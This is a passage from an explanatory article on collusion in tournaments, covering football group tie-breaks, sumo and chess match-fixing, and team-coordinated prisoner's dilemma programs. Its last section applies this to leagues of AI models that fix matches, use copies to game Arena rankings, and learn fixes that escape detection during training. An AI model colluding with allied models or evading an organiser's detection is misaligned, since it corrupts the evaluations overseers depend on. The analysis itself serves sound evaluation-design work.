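| Win | C | A and C |

B qualifies only if it loses. Dagaev and Sonin proved that no reasonable rule for passing on vacant places avoids this problem. Their theorem applies when there are at least four teams, more teams than places, and at least two round-robin tournaments that each award at least one place. Each tournament must rank teams with better records of wins and draws higher, and a vacant place must go to the next team in one of the rankings. Under these conditions, some set of results always lets a team qualify by losing a match when winning it would have eliminated the team. In a single round-robin tournament ranked this way, no team acting alone has a reason to lose, so the problem comes from combining tournaments.

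Most European countries awarded their places in international football through a league and a knockout cup. In May 2012 this nearly gave Lokomotiv Moscow a reason to lose its last league match, against Spartak Moscow. Russia had two places in the Champions League, the top European club competition, and four in the less prestigious Europa League. One of the Europa League places went to the beaten cup finalist if the cup winner finished in the league's top two, or to the sixth team in the league if the cup winner finished third to fifth. Dagaev and Sonin consider what would have happened if Dynamo Moscow had beaten Rubin Kazan in the cup final and certain other league results had gone its way.

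| Lokomotiv's result against Spartak | Dynamo's league position | Who gets the last Europa League place |
|---|---|---|
| Win or draw | Second | Rubin, as beaten cup finalist |
| Loss | Third | Lokomotiv, as sixth in the league |

Lokomotiv would have finished sixth whatever its result, but only a defeat would have lifted Spartak above Dynamo and taken the place away from Rubin. The situation never arose, because Rubin won the cup. Dagaev and Sonin compared four ways of reassigning places in a system with one league and one cup, and proved that the only safe one is to give every vacant place to the next team in the league. The organiser gives up almost nothing by adopting this rule, which makes it one of the few complete remedies in this area.

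Comparing teams from different groups can have a similar effect. In European qualifying for the 2014 World Cup, the runners-up of nine groups competed for eight play-off places. Most groups had six teams but one had five, so the organisers ignored a runner-up's results against the sixth-placed team to make the comparison fair. Suppose a runner-up has drawn both its matches against a weak team, A, and won the first of two against another, B. The runner-up counts 2 points from its draws with A if B finishes sixth, but 3 from its win over B if A does. It can therefore gain a point by losing the second match to B, if that lifts B above A.

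### How ties are broken

The organisers of the 2004 European Championship separated teams on equal points by first comparing their results against each other. In the last round of one group, Sweden played Denmark while Italy played Bulgaria.

| Before the last round | Points | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 4 | +5 |
| Denmark | 4 | +2 |
| Italy | 2 | 0 |
| Bulgaria | 0 | −7 |

If Sweden and Denmark drew and Italy won, all three would have 5 points. All the matches among them would also have been draws, so the number of goals each team scored in those matches would decide their ranking. Italy had scored only one goal against the other two. A 2–2 draw would give Denmark two such goals and Sweden three, eliminating Italy however many goals it scored against Bulgaria. The match ended 2–2, and both teams denied any arrangement. If overall goal difference had come first, no draw would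 have guaranteed that both teams qualified, since Italy could have overtaken Denmark by beating Bulgaria heavily.

In general, head-to-head results from earlier rounds are already fixed, whereas a team can change its goal difference until the final whistle. In *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion*, Csató (2024) identified every collusion opportunity that exists in a four-team group only because of the head-to-head rule, then simulated the six groups of the 2024 European Championship a million times under each of three schedules. The rule raised the probability of a last-round match vulnerable to collusion by 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. Some of these matches guarantee both opponents a top-two place. Others secure second and third place only if the parallel match goes a certain way, and these matter mainly where third-placed teams can qualify.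 Changing the order of the matches made little difference to the total.

Csató urged organisers to make goal difference the first tie-breaker, as FIFA did at the time. FIFA switched to head-to-head results for the 2026 World Cup.

### Groups of three

FIFA originally planned to split the 2026 World Cup, the first with 48 teams, into 16 groups of three, with two teams advancing from each. In a group of three, one team must sit out the last match, so simultaneous kick-offs are impossible and the two teams playing can know which results would put them both through, as in 1982. Guyon identified the exact conditions under which those two teams can eliminate the idle one.

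| Idle team's record | Result that eliminates it |
|---|---|
| One draw and one loss | Any draw |
| Two draws | A draw with enough goals |
| One win and one loss, with a goal difference of zero or below | A win, by the right margin, for the team that it beat |

For example, suppose A beats B 1–0 and loses 2–0 to C. If B then beats C 1–0, all three have 3 points, but C still wins the group on goal difference, with B second and A last.

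Guyon estimated the risk of collusion for a group with one strong, one middling and one weak team, using win probabilities that he made up for illustration. If the strongest team plays the first two matches, the other two have an opportunity to collude about 15% of the time, because the strongest team has often qualified by then. If either of the other teams plays the first two matches, the figure is about 50%. Across 16 groups, this means about two opportunities per tournament with the best schedule and eight with the worst. Even the best schedule is unfair to the strongest team, which is the only possible victim.

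FIFA considered banning draws and deciding level matches by penalty shootout. Guyon calculated that if the winner of the shootout took all three points, the risk of collusion would fall from about 15% to 10% under the best schedule, and from 50% to around 33% under the others. But the ban would more often allow a team to lose its last match and still win the group. In some cases, a team could also eliminate the team not playing by deliberately losing the shootout, without harming itself.

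In March 2023 FIFA dropped the plan in favour of 12 groups of four. Guyon reports direct exchanges with FIFA before the decision, though his account doesn't establish how much his work influenced it. The risk of collusion was clearly one of the reasons. Csató and Gyimesi (2025), in *Increasing competitiveness by imbalanced groups*, quote FIFA's explanation that the new format "mitigates the risk of collusion". Guajardo and Krumer point out in *Tournament design for a FIFA World Cup with 12 four-team groups* that it does not eliminate that risk.

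Groups of three might have worked with other changes. Csató and Gyimesi report that Stronka simulated two such changes in 2024: breaking ties by a lottery weighted by goal difference, and choosing the order of matches according to earlier results. Together, these changes cut the expected number of high-risk matches in a 48-team World Cup from 5.5 to 0.26. Both figures are for 16 groups of three, so they don't measure the benefit of switching to groups of four.

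Guyon's conditions show why the two changes work well together. If the winner of the first match also plays the second, it can't finish with one draw and one loss. It then sits out the last match, and is in danger only if it lost its second match by at least as much as it won the first. Even then, its opponents need a three-way tie to eliminate it, and with a lottery they can't be sure how the tie will be broken. Most of the remaining danger arises when the first match is drawn and the team that plays again loses.

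Troyano (2023), in *A new competition format to avoid collusion in three-team sports tournaments*, also simulated groups of three in which the match order is not fixed in advance. This made the risk of collusion comparable to that in the four-team groups at past World Cups.

Schedules that depend on results already exist in beach volleyball, where some groups play only two rounds and the first decides who meets in the second. Di Mattia and Krumer, cited by Csató and Gyimesi, found that the professional game's move to two rounds in 2017 did not affect how often favourites won or how well the tournament worked. But they were studying sporting quality, and the evidence that flexible schedules reduce collusion still comes from simulations, as does the evidence for weighted lotteries. World Cups used to draw lots when every other tie-breaker failed, but in 2026 FIFA replaced the draw with its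 world ranking.

Collusion can still pay in a competition without small groups. In 2024 UEFA, European football's governing body, replaced the groups in its club competitions with leagues of 36 teams, in which each team plays only six or eight of the others. *A probabilistic match classification model for low-scoring sports* (Csató and Gyimesi, 2026) found that a higher proportion of last-round matches were potentially collusive in the new format than in the old one. In the match between Borac Banja Luka and Omonia, for example, a goalless draw gave Borac a 100% chance of advancing and Omonia 98%, whereas losing 1–0 would have left Borac with 50% and Omonia with 29%.

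### Austria v Algeria, 2026

The 2026 World Cup had 12 groups of four teams. The top two in each group filled 24 of the 32 knockout places, and FIFA gave the other eight to the best third-placed teams. Third-placed teams were ranked against each other even though their groups finished on different days. The Standard's *Ghosts of Gijon linger as new World Cup format encourages collusion* (2026) explained during the tournament that Scotland had to play its last match without knowing whether a narrow defeat would be enough to qualify, while Austria and Algeria, in one of the last groups to finish, would know exactly what they needed.

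They met on 27 June with 3 points each, since both had beaten Jordan and lost to Argentina. Iran had already finished third in another group, also with 3 points.

| Result | Austria | Algeria | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria wins | Through | Out | Through |
| Draw | Through, in second place | Through, in third place | Out |
| Algeria wins | Out | Through, in second place | Through |

The team that finished second would face Spain, the European champions, so people speculated before the match that both sides would try to avoid second place. Both coaches denied they would rig the result, according to Prothom Alo's *Algeria, Austria draw to advance in World Cup, Iran eliminated* (2026).

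Austria led twice and Algeria equalised twice, the second time after an hour of play. At 2–2 both teams slowed down and took few risks. Then Riyad Mahrez put Algeria ahead in the third minute of stoppage time, which would have eliminated Austria and kept Iran in the tournament. Three minutes later the substitute Sasa Kalajdzic headed in Austria's equaliser, and the 3–3 draw eliminated Iran.

Kabbour (2026) reports in *The Algeria-Austria Draw Left Football’s Integrity in Question* that Iranian supporters accused the teams of collusion and called on FIFA to examine the closing stages. Austria's coach, Ralf Rangnick, rejected the charge and said the ending showed neither side had agreed to protect the draw. Algeria's coach, Vladimir Petkovic, called the game "a little crazy" and spoke of his team's efforts to come back. By early July, the Iranian federation had published no evidence of an agreement,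 and FIFA was reportedly not expected to investigate.

An incentive to draw does not prove that the teams agreed to do so. The slow play at 2–2 is what one would expect if each team had independently decided that a draw was good enough. Algeria's late goal is harder to reconcile with a pact, since Algeria was already going through at 2–2 and a win would have moved it into second place, to face Spain instead of Switzerland. Still, the ending shows only that no pact lasted to the final minute. Iran's own match against Egypt, in which a draw had looked likely to suit both teams, also ended in a draw, but the point wasn't enough for Iran to advance.

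The effect of incentives is easier to see across many matches. Csató and Gyimesi cite Medina's finding that at past World Cups and European Championships, teams drew significantly more often when a draw benefited both. This pattern suggests that players respond to the standings, though it doesn't show which of those draws, if any, the teams arranged.

To estimate how often the 2026 rules create such incentives, Csató and Gyimesi simulated the group stage and looked for last-round matches in which both teams had more to lose by conceding than to gain by scoring. These made up about 4.7% of the last round, or roughly one match per tournament, compared with 3.1% under the format used from 2010 to 2022. The share of matches in which neither team had much at stake grew far more, from less than 20% to almost 40%. The expansion to 48 teams caused much of this increase by making the groups more uneven,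 and the head-to-head rule added 5.6 percentage points. But the extra qualifying places also gave many teams that had lost their first two matches a reason to attack in the third.

The order of matches matters more when third place can be enough to qualify. Csató reports estimates by Chater and colleagues for the 2026 format, with goal difference as the first tie-breaker, that put the risk of a collusive match at 2.8% if the two strongest teams in a group meet in the last round and 9.5% if the strongest plays the weakest then. These are worst-case figures for the last group to finish, where the teams know exactly what a third-placed team needs to qualify.

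Medina has proposed a 48-team format that would end the comparison between third-placed teams. Only the top two in each group would qualify, and the best group winners would skip a knockout round. Two opponents could still both qualify by drawing, but a team that settled for a draw might lose its chance to skip a round.

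## What happens when entrants meet repeatedly or one team fields many?

In the football groups, a single result could send both opponents to the next round. In most other contests, a fixed match has a loser, who needs a reason to give up the win. Two common reasons other than a bribe are that the winner may return the favour at a later meeting, or that both entrants may belong to a team that cares only about its combined result.

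### When a favour is worth giving

Suppose that losing on purpose costs the loser c and gives the winner b, and that the two will later face the same situation with their roles reversed. Let q be the value today of one unit of benefit expected at the next meeting. It is below 1 because the partners may never meet again and because later rewards usually count for less. The returned favour is then worth qb today, so the first favour is worth giving if

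qb > c.

The partner must also want to return the favour after pocketing its own gain. Suppose the two intend to keep taking turns, and each will stop helping for good if the other ever refuses. Whoever is due to lose next can then expect

−c + qb − q²c + q³b − … = (qb − c)/(1 − q²),

which is positive exactly when qb is greater than c. The arrangement collapses if both know which meeting will be their last. Nobody has a reason to lose that one, so nobody has a reason to lose the one before it, and so on back to the start.

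In the circle of A, B and C, C gave up 1/3 of the prize by losing on purpose, and A gained 2/3. A wholly selfish C would refuse this as a one-off deal, but accepts it if it expects the favour back and q is above 1/2. In general, an entrant with selfishness parameter λ accepts a one-off deal when b is greater than (1 + λ)c. A wholly selfish entrant that expects the favour back accepts when b is greater than c/q, so repetition makes it act as if its λ were only 1/q − 1.

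This considerably weakens the guarantees for single tournaments. No rule that always picks an undefeated entrant can deter every pair whose λ is below 1, so none can deter every pair whose q is above 1/2. The 2026 rule that works at λ = 2 is safe only if q is 1/3 or less. These figures assume that the same opportunity recurs, which may be rare in a large league.

Win-share scoring resists collusion better because it makes b equal to c, so qb can't exceed c. This holds only if every win is worth the same.

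### Sumo wrestlers and the eighth win

In professional sumo, a wrestler's eighth win in a tournament is worth far more than the others. Six times a year, the 66 top wrestlers each fight 15 bouts. Those who win at least eight rise in the rankings, which determine their pay, and the rest fall. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt (2002) found that an ordinary win moved a wrestler up about three places and the eighth win about 11, and they valued each place at roughly $3,000 a year. If a wrestler with seven wins meets an opponent with eight on the last day, the opponent can lose on purpose, giving up about three places so that the wrestler gains about 11.

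Duggan and Levitt analysed more than 32,000 bouts between 281 wrestlers from 1989 to 2000. Wrestlers finished with eight wins 26.0% of the time and with seven only 12.2% of the time, although by chance each would happen 19.6% of the time. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win beat opponents who didn't about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If match-fixing explains all of that excess, about half of these bouts were fixed.

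Extra effort by wrestlers with more at stake doesn't explain the results when the same two men met again. The figures below cover bouts from the last three days of a tournament in which one wrestler's eighth win was in doubt and his opponent's was not.

| Meeting between the same two wrestlers | Change in the win rate of the one who needed the win |
|---|---|
| One or two meetings before | −0.2 points |
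| The crucial bout | +15.1 points |
| Next meeting | −7.3 points |
| The meeting after that | −0.2 points |

Wrestlers who had won the crucial bout did suddenly worse at the next meeting, but those who had lost it, and so owed nothing, did not.

Other findings also fit the condition qb > c. The excess wins vanished when the opponent was competing for one of the tournament's special prizes and so had much more to lose. They also vanished in three tournaments held while the media were reporting allegations of match-fixing. Two former wrestlers publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the accused met, the win rate of the one who needed the win was 26 percentage points higher than usual. Bouts involving a wrestler named as clean showed no significant excess.

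The evidence about q itself is weaker. Pairs who had met more often in the previous year did not fix more bouts, and wrestlers in their last year did only slightly worse in crucial bouts, a difference that could be due to chance. This may be because most pairs were already likely enough to meet again for trading favours to work, since 74% did so within a year. Their training stables also seem to have traded favours. A wrestler did better in a crucial bout if other wrestlers from the same two stables had also tended to win theirs. A stable outlasts any one career, so it can promise to repay a favour even when the wrestler who received it is about to retire.

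Wrestlers can't have repaid these favours with wins alone. Duggan and Levitt estimated that they returned only about two-thirds of the excess wins at the next meeting. The returned win was usually an ordinary one, worth three places, so an opponent who gave up three places in the first match would have ended up worse off. Rumours had long suggested that cash made up the difference, but the match results could not show this.

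The sumo association denied that wrestlers were fixing bouts until February 2011, when text messages on phones that police had seized in a gambling investigation proved it. Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, repeated the analysis on 390,000 matches from 1988 to 2012. They reproduced the original result for the 1990s and found that match-fixing had declined after 2000. The wrestlers whom the association punished had, on average, the most suspicious results. From May 2011 the excess wins were too few to detect, although the data cover little more than a year after that. The eighth win mattered as much as before, so the most likely explanation is that wrestlers now expected to be caught.

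Hori and Iwamoto also asked why some wrestlers would swap wins and others would buy them. A grand champion would rather pay cash because he has the money and expects to need most of his wins in the next tournament too. An ordinary wrestler has less money, and further wins are worth much less to him once he has eight, so he would rather return the favour by losing a later match. Favours are easiest to trade when each partner's need for a win varies from one meeting to the next.

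### Soviet grandmasters at Curaçao

When both entrants belong to one team, nobody has to return the favour, and it pays whenever b is greater than c.

In 1962 eight chess players, five of them Soviet, met in Curaçao to decide who would challenge the world champion. Each was due to play every other player four times. Tigran Petrosian, Paul Keres and Efim Geller drew all twelve of their games with one another, and Petrosian won the tournament. The American Bobby Fischer, who came fourth, wrote that there could be "no honest competition for the world championship". *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?* recounts that he accused Petrosian, Keres, Geller and Viktor Korchnoi of arranging draws in advance, and Korchnoi of deliberately losing to the other three.

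A draw in chess gives each player half a point, so a game between two Soviet players earned them one point in total whatever the result, as it would under win-share scoring. But such scoring removes the incentive to fix a match only if the match has no effect on any other. A player who agrees to a quick draw avoids the risk of losing and saves his energy for his next foreign opponent.

Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, tested whether Soviet players had acted as a cartel in this way, using games from international qualifying tournaments and Soviet national ones between 1940 and 1978. The results were consistent with agreed draws but not with honest competition. They then simulated the period's five Candidates tournaments, the final qualifying events, all of which Soviet players had won. They estimated that Soviet players had a 60% chance of winning all five with collusion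 and a 25% chance without it. Their 2006 working paper had suggested a larger effect, with a chance above 75% under collusion, according to WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006).

A sweep that had a one-in-four chance of happening without cheating is weak evidence of cheating, so the case depends on the pattern of draws. That pattern does not establish whether the players explicitly agreed to draw or each understood that a draw suited them both.

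For the next world championship cycle, FIDE, the international chess federation, replaced the all-play-all tournament with knockout matches. Only one of the two players in a match can advance, so they can't both gain on a third player by drawing with each other. Compatriots could still decide beforehand which of them should go through, either to save energy or to advance the one with the better chance against the next opponent, as Weak did when it threw its match to Strong in the random knockout.

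### The prisoner's dilemma contest of 2004

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. In each round, each program got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Every program played every other, and the one with the highest total won. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move.

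For the twentieth anniversary in 2004, the organisers allowed each team to submit several programs. The University of Southampton submitted 112 of the 223 entries. The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each Southampton program began every game with a fixed sequence of moves that the others could recognise. Most were ordinary members, meant to help one of a few leaders. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes how the two types played after the opening.

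| Pairing | Play after the opening | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Member and its leader | Member cooperates, leader defects | 0 for the member, 5 for the leader |
| Two members | Both cooperate | 3 each |
| Member and an outsider | Member always defects | At most 1 for the outsider |
| Leader and an outsider | Leader plays tit for tat | Depends on the outsider |

The members thus raised their leader's score and held down everyone else's. Southampton's programs came first, second and third. In the league without random errors, the winner scored 117,057 points and the best program from outside the team scored 100,611, according to results reproduced in Slany and Kienreich's *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Many Southampton programs that had sacrificed their own scores finished at the bottom of the table, as Grossman reported in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's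 Dilemma* (2004).

A second league added noise, so programs sometimes made the wrong move by accident. If one move in ten goes wrong, two programs that recognize each other by a seven-move code will both complete it without a mistake only 23% of the time. Rogers and colleagues treated this as the problem of sending a message over an unreliable connection and used the standard solution, an error-correcting code. Their 2004 code also took seven moves but tolerated one mistake by each program, which raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72%. Their 2005 code took 15 moves and tolerated three mistakes by each program, which raised the chance to 89%.

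The programs also guarded against impostors. A member that had classified its opponent as a teammate would switch to defecting if that opponent defected too often. Leaders had a separate code, and an outsider had little chance to learn it because any two programs met only once.

### What would have stopped Southampton?

A moderate limit on entries would not have stopped Southampton from winning. Nick Jennings, who led the team, told Grossman that it had entered far too many programs and "would have won with around 20". The organisers of the 2005 contest limited each institution to 20 entries, and Southampton won the noisy league again, by 5%. In the league without noise, three of the top four places went to representatives of different teams, since many other researchers had copied the idea. Simulations by Rogers and colleagues suggest that even a limit of 20 is far too high in a small field.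 With noise, a team of three among 18 outsiders won 86% of tournaments, and a team of two won 48%.

The remaining option is to allow only one entry per team, which the organisers tried in a separate league in 2005. This works only if the organisers know who belongs to which team. Nobody noticed in 2004 when Slany and Kienreich submitted extra programs under the name of Constantin Ionescu, an invented Romanian student whose emails they filled with deliberate mistakes.

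Collusion is also hard to detect from the moves. When Slany and Kienreich came a close second in the single-entry league, they examined the winner's games and found two low-ranked programs that kept cooperating while the winner defected against them. The two programs seemed to be sacrificing their own scores to help the winner, but they had done the same for Slany and Kienreich's entry. Because Slany and Kienreich knew their own entry was honest, they concluded that the winner probably was too.

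They also proved that no general procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether one will end up always cooperating while the other always defects. This matters less in practice, because a tournament game has a limited number of rounds and the organisers can watch it. They have more difficulty telling a planned sacrifice from bad play.

Other researchers proposed holding repeated tournaments and eliminating the lowest scorer after each one, so that the members who sacrifice themselves are removed before their leader can benefit much. This helps somewhat when there is no noise, but it can backfire when there is, because noise disrupts cooperation among honest programs more than among teammates who have recognised each other. The self-sacrificing members then outscore most outsiders. When Rogers and colleagues eliminated the program with the lowest total over all tournaments so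 far, a team of three or more won every time. Eliminating the program with the lowest score in only the latest tournament cut the success rate of a team of five from 96% to 55%, but mainly by making the results more random.

Ranking teams by their average score would have removed the reason to sacrifice members. A member and its leader earn 5 points between them in each round but would earn 6 if both cooperated, so a team playing for its average would not use a leader. Under this ranking, Southampton would probably not have won the league without noise, because many of its programs finished at the bottom.

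But a team would still benefit from recognising its own members, because they could safely cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. In the noisy simulations, a team of five averaged 2.35 points a round even with four members serving a leader, while the best outsider got 2.22. Teammates have this advantage because two programs in a prisoner's dilemma can raise their combined score by cooperating. They can't do so in a league that counts only wins, so a team ranked by its average there could gain only by doing better against outsiders.

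## How would the tournament theorems apply to a league of AI models?

The theorems for a single prize assume that everyone knows who would beat whom, that only the winner gains anything, and that nobody can add entrants. A league of AI models can break all three assumptions. A model may beat an opponent on one run and lose to it on the next, a developer may keep several models for further training, and anyone who has a model can easily enter copies of it.

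Allied models may also have a selfishness parameter λ close to zero. The limits on joint gain already allow for this, but the possibility is a reason to choose Randomized Death Match over the rule by Ding and colleagues that works at λ = 2.

### Matches that depend on luck

Throwing a match is worth less when later matches are uncertain, because the partner who goes through may lose anyway. Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, worked out how much less. They assume that results are independent of each other and that no entrant wins any match with a probability above 1/2 + ε. Under both Randomized Death Match and a knockout with a random draw, a pair can then gain at most

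ε/3 + 2ε²/3 = 1/3 × (1/2 + ε) × 2ε.

No rule that always picks an undefeated entrant can guarantee a lower limit.

Each factor on the right corresponds to a condition that must hold for a fix to benefit the partners. They must meet while their match still matters, and the random pairings limit the chance of that to 1/3. The fix must change the result, which has probability at most 1/2 + ε because the intended winner might have won honestly. The intended winner must then do better in the remaining rounds than its partner would have, which adds at most 2ε to the chance of winning the prize.

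| Highest win probability in any match | Most that a pair can gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 58% | 3% of the prize |
| 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 100% | 33% |

AI models can be very evenly matched. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that on Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, the top model beat the 20th-ranked one only 58% of the time. In a league where no model beat another more often than that, fixing a match would be worth about 3% of the prize.

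A developer who wants a reliable ranking will try to remove luck from the results. If the organiser runs 101 games per pairing and records only the majority winner, a model that wins 58% of single games wins the pairing about 95% of the time. The limit on a colluding pair's gain then rises to about 28%. It is also doubtful that copies of one model win or lose independently, since an opponent that has found a weakness in one copy will probably beat the others too.

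### Keeping more than one model

When a league keeps several models, each place in it is a prize. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes* (Dale, Fielding and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to any list of prizes in which a higher rank never earns a smaller prize than a lower one. The paper's rule, Nested Randomized King of the Hill, picks an entrant at random and ranks everyone who beat it above it and everyone who lost to it below. It then does the same within each group until it has ranked the whole field. An undefeated entrant always comes first. If every prize is between 0 and 1, no pair can gain more than 1/3 by fixing its match, the same limit as for a single prize.

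Allies may gain more from fixing matches in a different way, though. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C, and the league keeps two of the three. If A and C are allies and play honestly, only A gets through. If A loses to C on purpose, the results form a cycle and each of the three has a 2/3 chance of a place, so the allies average 4/3 places between them instead of 1.

If prizes fall in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last, an entrant's expected prize under this rule is its number of wins divided by n − 1, where n is the number of entrants. As under win-share scoring, a coalition of any size therefore gains nothing by fixing its internal matches or losing to outsiders.

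The table again uses the circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Here A and C are allies. If C deliberately loses to A, then A finishes first, B second and C last.

| Prizes for first, second and third | Allies' expected total if honest | Total after C loses to A on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1, 1/2, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 4/3 | 1 |

With the evenly spaced prizes in the middle row, the allies expect 1 out of a total of 3/2 either way, or 2/3 of the money. Win-share scoring would give them the same share for two wins out of three. Both schemes also have the same drawback, which is that an undefeated entrant gets only a small share of the total.

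Dale and colleagues also showed that if no prize is more than d away from its evenly spaced value, a coalition of k can gain at most 2kd. This limit is useful only when d is small. For example, a league that keeps the best five of ten models gives fifth place a prize of 1, where even spacing would give 5/9. The resulting limit on a pair's gain is far weaker than the general limit of 1/3.

None of these payment schemes helps if the developer deploys only the top model, because the real payoff is then winner-take-all. In the circle, A and C would still have two wins out of three between them after fixing their match, but the chance that one of them is deployed would rise from 2/3 to 1. Hays and colleagues similarly assume that companies on Arena gain only from having the top-ranked model in some category, such as open-weight models or models below a certain price.

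Training models only on win-share points would not reward them for fixing who wins the title. But if the developer chose which model to deploy based on league results, that choice would still favour any model whose allies had lost to it. A developer could avoid this by choosing the model with a separate test that the other entrants cannot influence, and using the league only for training.

### When copies enter the league

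Suppose five developers enter a league, and one submits six copies of its model while the others submit one model each. The ten entrants play 45 matches, 15 of them between copies. Under win-share scoring, the copies collect 15 wins, or a third of the prize, even if they lose every match against outsiders. A single entry that lost every match would get nothing. So although win-share scoring removes the reason to fix a match between copies, it gives developers a reason to enter copies.

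A rule that awards the whole prize to one winner can prevent a developer from gaining by entering weak copies of its model. Under Randomized Death Match, six copies that lose to every outsider can never win, because only an outsider can eliminate an outsider. But if there are six copies and four outsiders, and each entrant has an even chance in every match, the developer has a 60% chance of winning, compared with 20% if it had entered only one copy.

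Luck therefore makes throwing a match less profitable but entering extra copies of a model more profitable, because each copy is another chance to win and the developer needs only one winner. The copies don't have to lose on purpose or even recognise each other.

Hays and colleagues proved that Arena's ranking method has this weakness. With enough models and votes, a developer gains by entering another copy of any model that has a real chance of topping a category the developer cares about, unless the developer is already certain to win there. In their simulations, which treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, where luck matters more.

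Arena itself provides some evidence. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted identical copies of a model to the site, then called Chatbot Arena, and one finished several places above the other, although their margins of error overlapped. At the time, some companies could privately test many variants and publish only the best result. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

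Copies can affect other entrants' ratings too. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows this for Elo, a rating system from chess, with an example in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. All three start with equal ratings, but adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating, because A loses to C, and raises B's, because B beats C.

Some rating methods ignore exact duplicates. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first one that works for games with any number of players, including games that are not strictly competitive. Such methods can stop many copies of a model from distorting everyone else's ratings. They probably can't remove the extra chances to win that come from entering copies, because two copies with different measured results no longer look like duplicates.

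### What the remedies cost

Changing how the league counts matches can reduce or remove the advantage of copies. The table shows the expected share of the prize for the developer with six copies.

| Scoring rule | Copies lose every outside match | All ten entrants are equally strong |
|---|---|---|
| Every win counts | 33% | 60% |
| Matches between one developer's entries don't count | 0% | 40% |
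| Each pair of developers shares one win, divided according to their results | 0% | 20% |
| Same developer with a single entry, for comparison | 0% | 20% |

Leaving out matches between a developer's own models stops copies from collecting wins from one another. But six copies still play 24 of the 30 remaining matches, so a developer with a decent model gains by entering more copies. The league also gives no information about which of a developer's own models is better. If one company runs the league to train its own models, this rule would leave no matches to score, so the company would have to exclude only matches between copies or close variants.

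Scoring by developer removes the advantage completely. With five developers there are ten pairs, and the number of entries doesn't affect how much any pair is worth. However, it ranks developers, and someone choosing a model needs a ranking of models.

An entry limit is simpler. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena let each company test no more than about three variants at once and ban companies from withdrawing scores. But a low limit excludes models that really are different, and it doesn't fix the weaknesses that Southampton exposed. Entrants can still hide who they belong to, and even three allies can dominate a small field.

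ANAC's *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* (2026) accepts several entries from one institution but requires each agent to be developed separately. This rules out copies, but it doesn't stop two independently written agents from favouring each other.

Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. The organiser then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. If a developer enters two copies, the one it ranked second can't finish ahead of the one it ranked first, so the developer gains nothing from a lucky result for the second copy. The organiser needs to know only which developer submitted each entry, not which entries are copies. The remaining benefit of copying shrinks towards zero as the number of votes grows.

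This method relies on developers to rank their models correctly and honestly. A developer might rank a slightly weaker open-weight model above a stronger model if the open-weight model could win its category, because otherwise an unlucky score for the stronger model would lower the open-weight model's score. Hays and colleagues suggest correcting scores separately within each category, or ignoring a developer's ranking where the votes clearly separate two models.

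### A league that keeps copies apart

The Supply Chain Management League, part of the same negotiation competition, has explicit rules about copies. Software agents run factories in a simulated market, negotiate with one another to buy and sell goods, and try to make the most profit. *Supply Chain Management League 2021* (Mohammed, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard track that allows at most one copy of each team's agent in any simulation, so copies never meet. The organisers' own agents help to fill the market.

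This takes computing time, because the organisers need many simulations to compare every agent with every other. *Supply Chain Management League (Standard)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that tests every possible group of agents and rotates each group through the same factories. With 14 agents in groups of three, this requires 1,092 simulations for each market.

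The 2021 league also had a collusion track, where several copies of an agent ran in the same market and were allowed to work together to corner it. From 2022, an agent's score in this track was its profit when it controlled several factories, minus its average profit when it controlled only one and the organisers' agents ran the others. Organisers of other leagues could use the same comparison to measure how much allied entries gain from each other's presence. An agent could improve its score by doing badly when it controlled only one factory, but the league's rules treated this as cheating. By 2026 the league had dropped the collusion track, and *Supply Chain Management League (OneShot)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) still allows at most one copy of an agent per simulation.

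### Would penalties work?

Where the rules leave something to gain, an organiser can try to deter collusion with penalties. If the partners care only about their expected total, collusion doesn't pay when

joint gain × prize < probability of detection × penalty.

Suppose the joint gain is 1/3, the prize is worth 900 and the organiser detects one fix in ten. The partners gain 300 on average, so the penalty must exceed 3,000. If the organiser also takes back the prize from partners it catches, the additional penalty only needs to exceed 2,100. If losing the prize is the only punishment, the organiser must catch more than a third of fixes.

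For a model in training, a penalty is a number subtracted from its reward, and it works by making the punished behaviour less likely. The organiser can choose any number, but many training methods cap or rescale rewards, so a penalty of 3,000 might change the model no more than a penalty of 10. If the organiser detects only one fixed match in ten, the rewards from the other nine still reinforce match-fixing. Training may also favour fixes that are harder to detect, which would lower the detection rate and raise the penalty needed.

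The penalty must also reach the right model. If two copies share parameters, an update after one is caught changes both. If they train separately, punishing only the copy that lost leaves the winner's reward intact. Removing a model from the league doesn't change its parameters, and the remaining models learn nothing from its removal.

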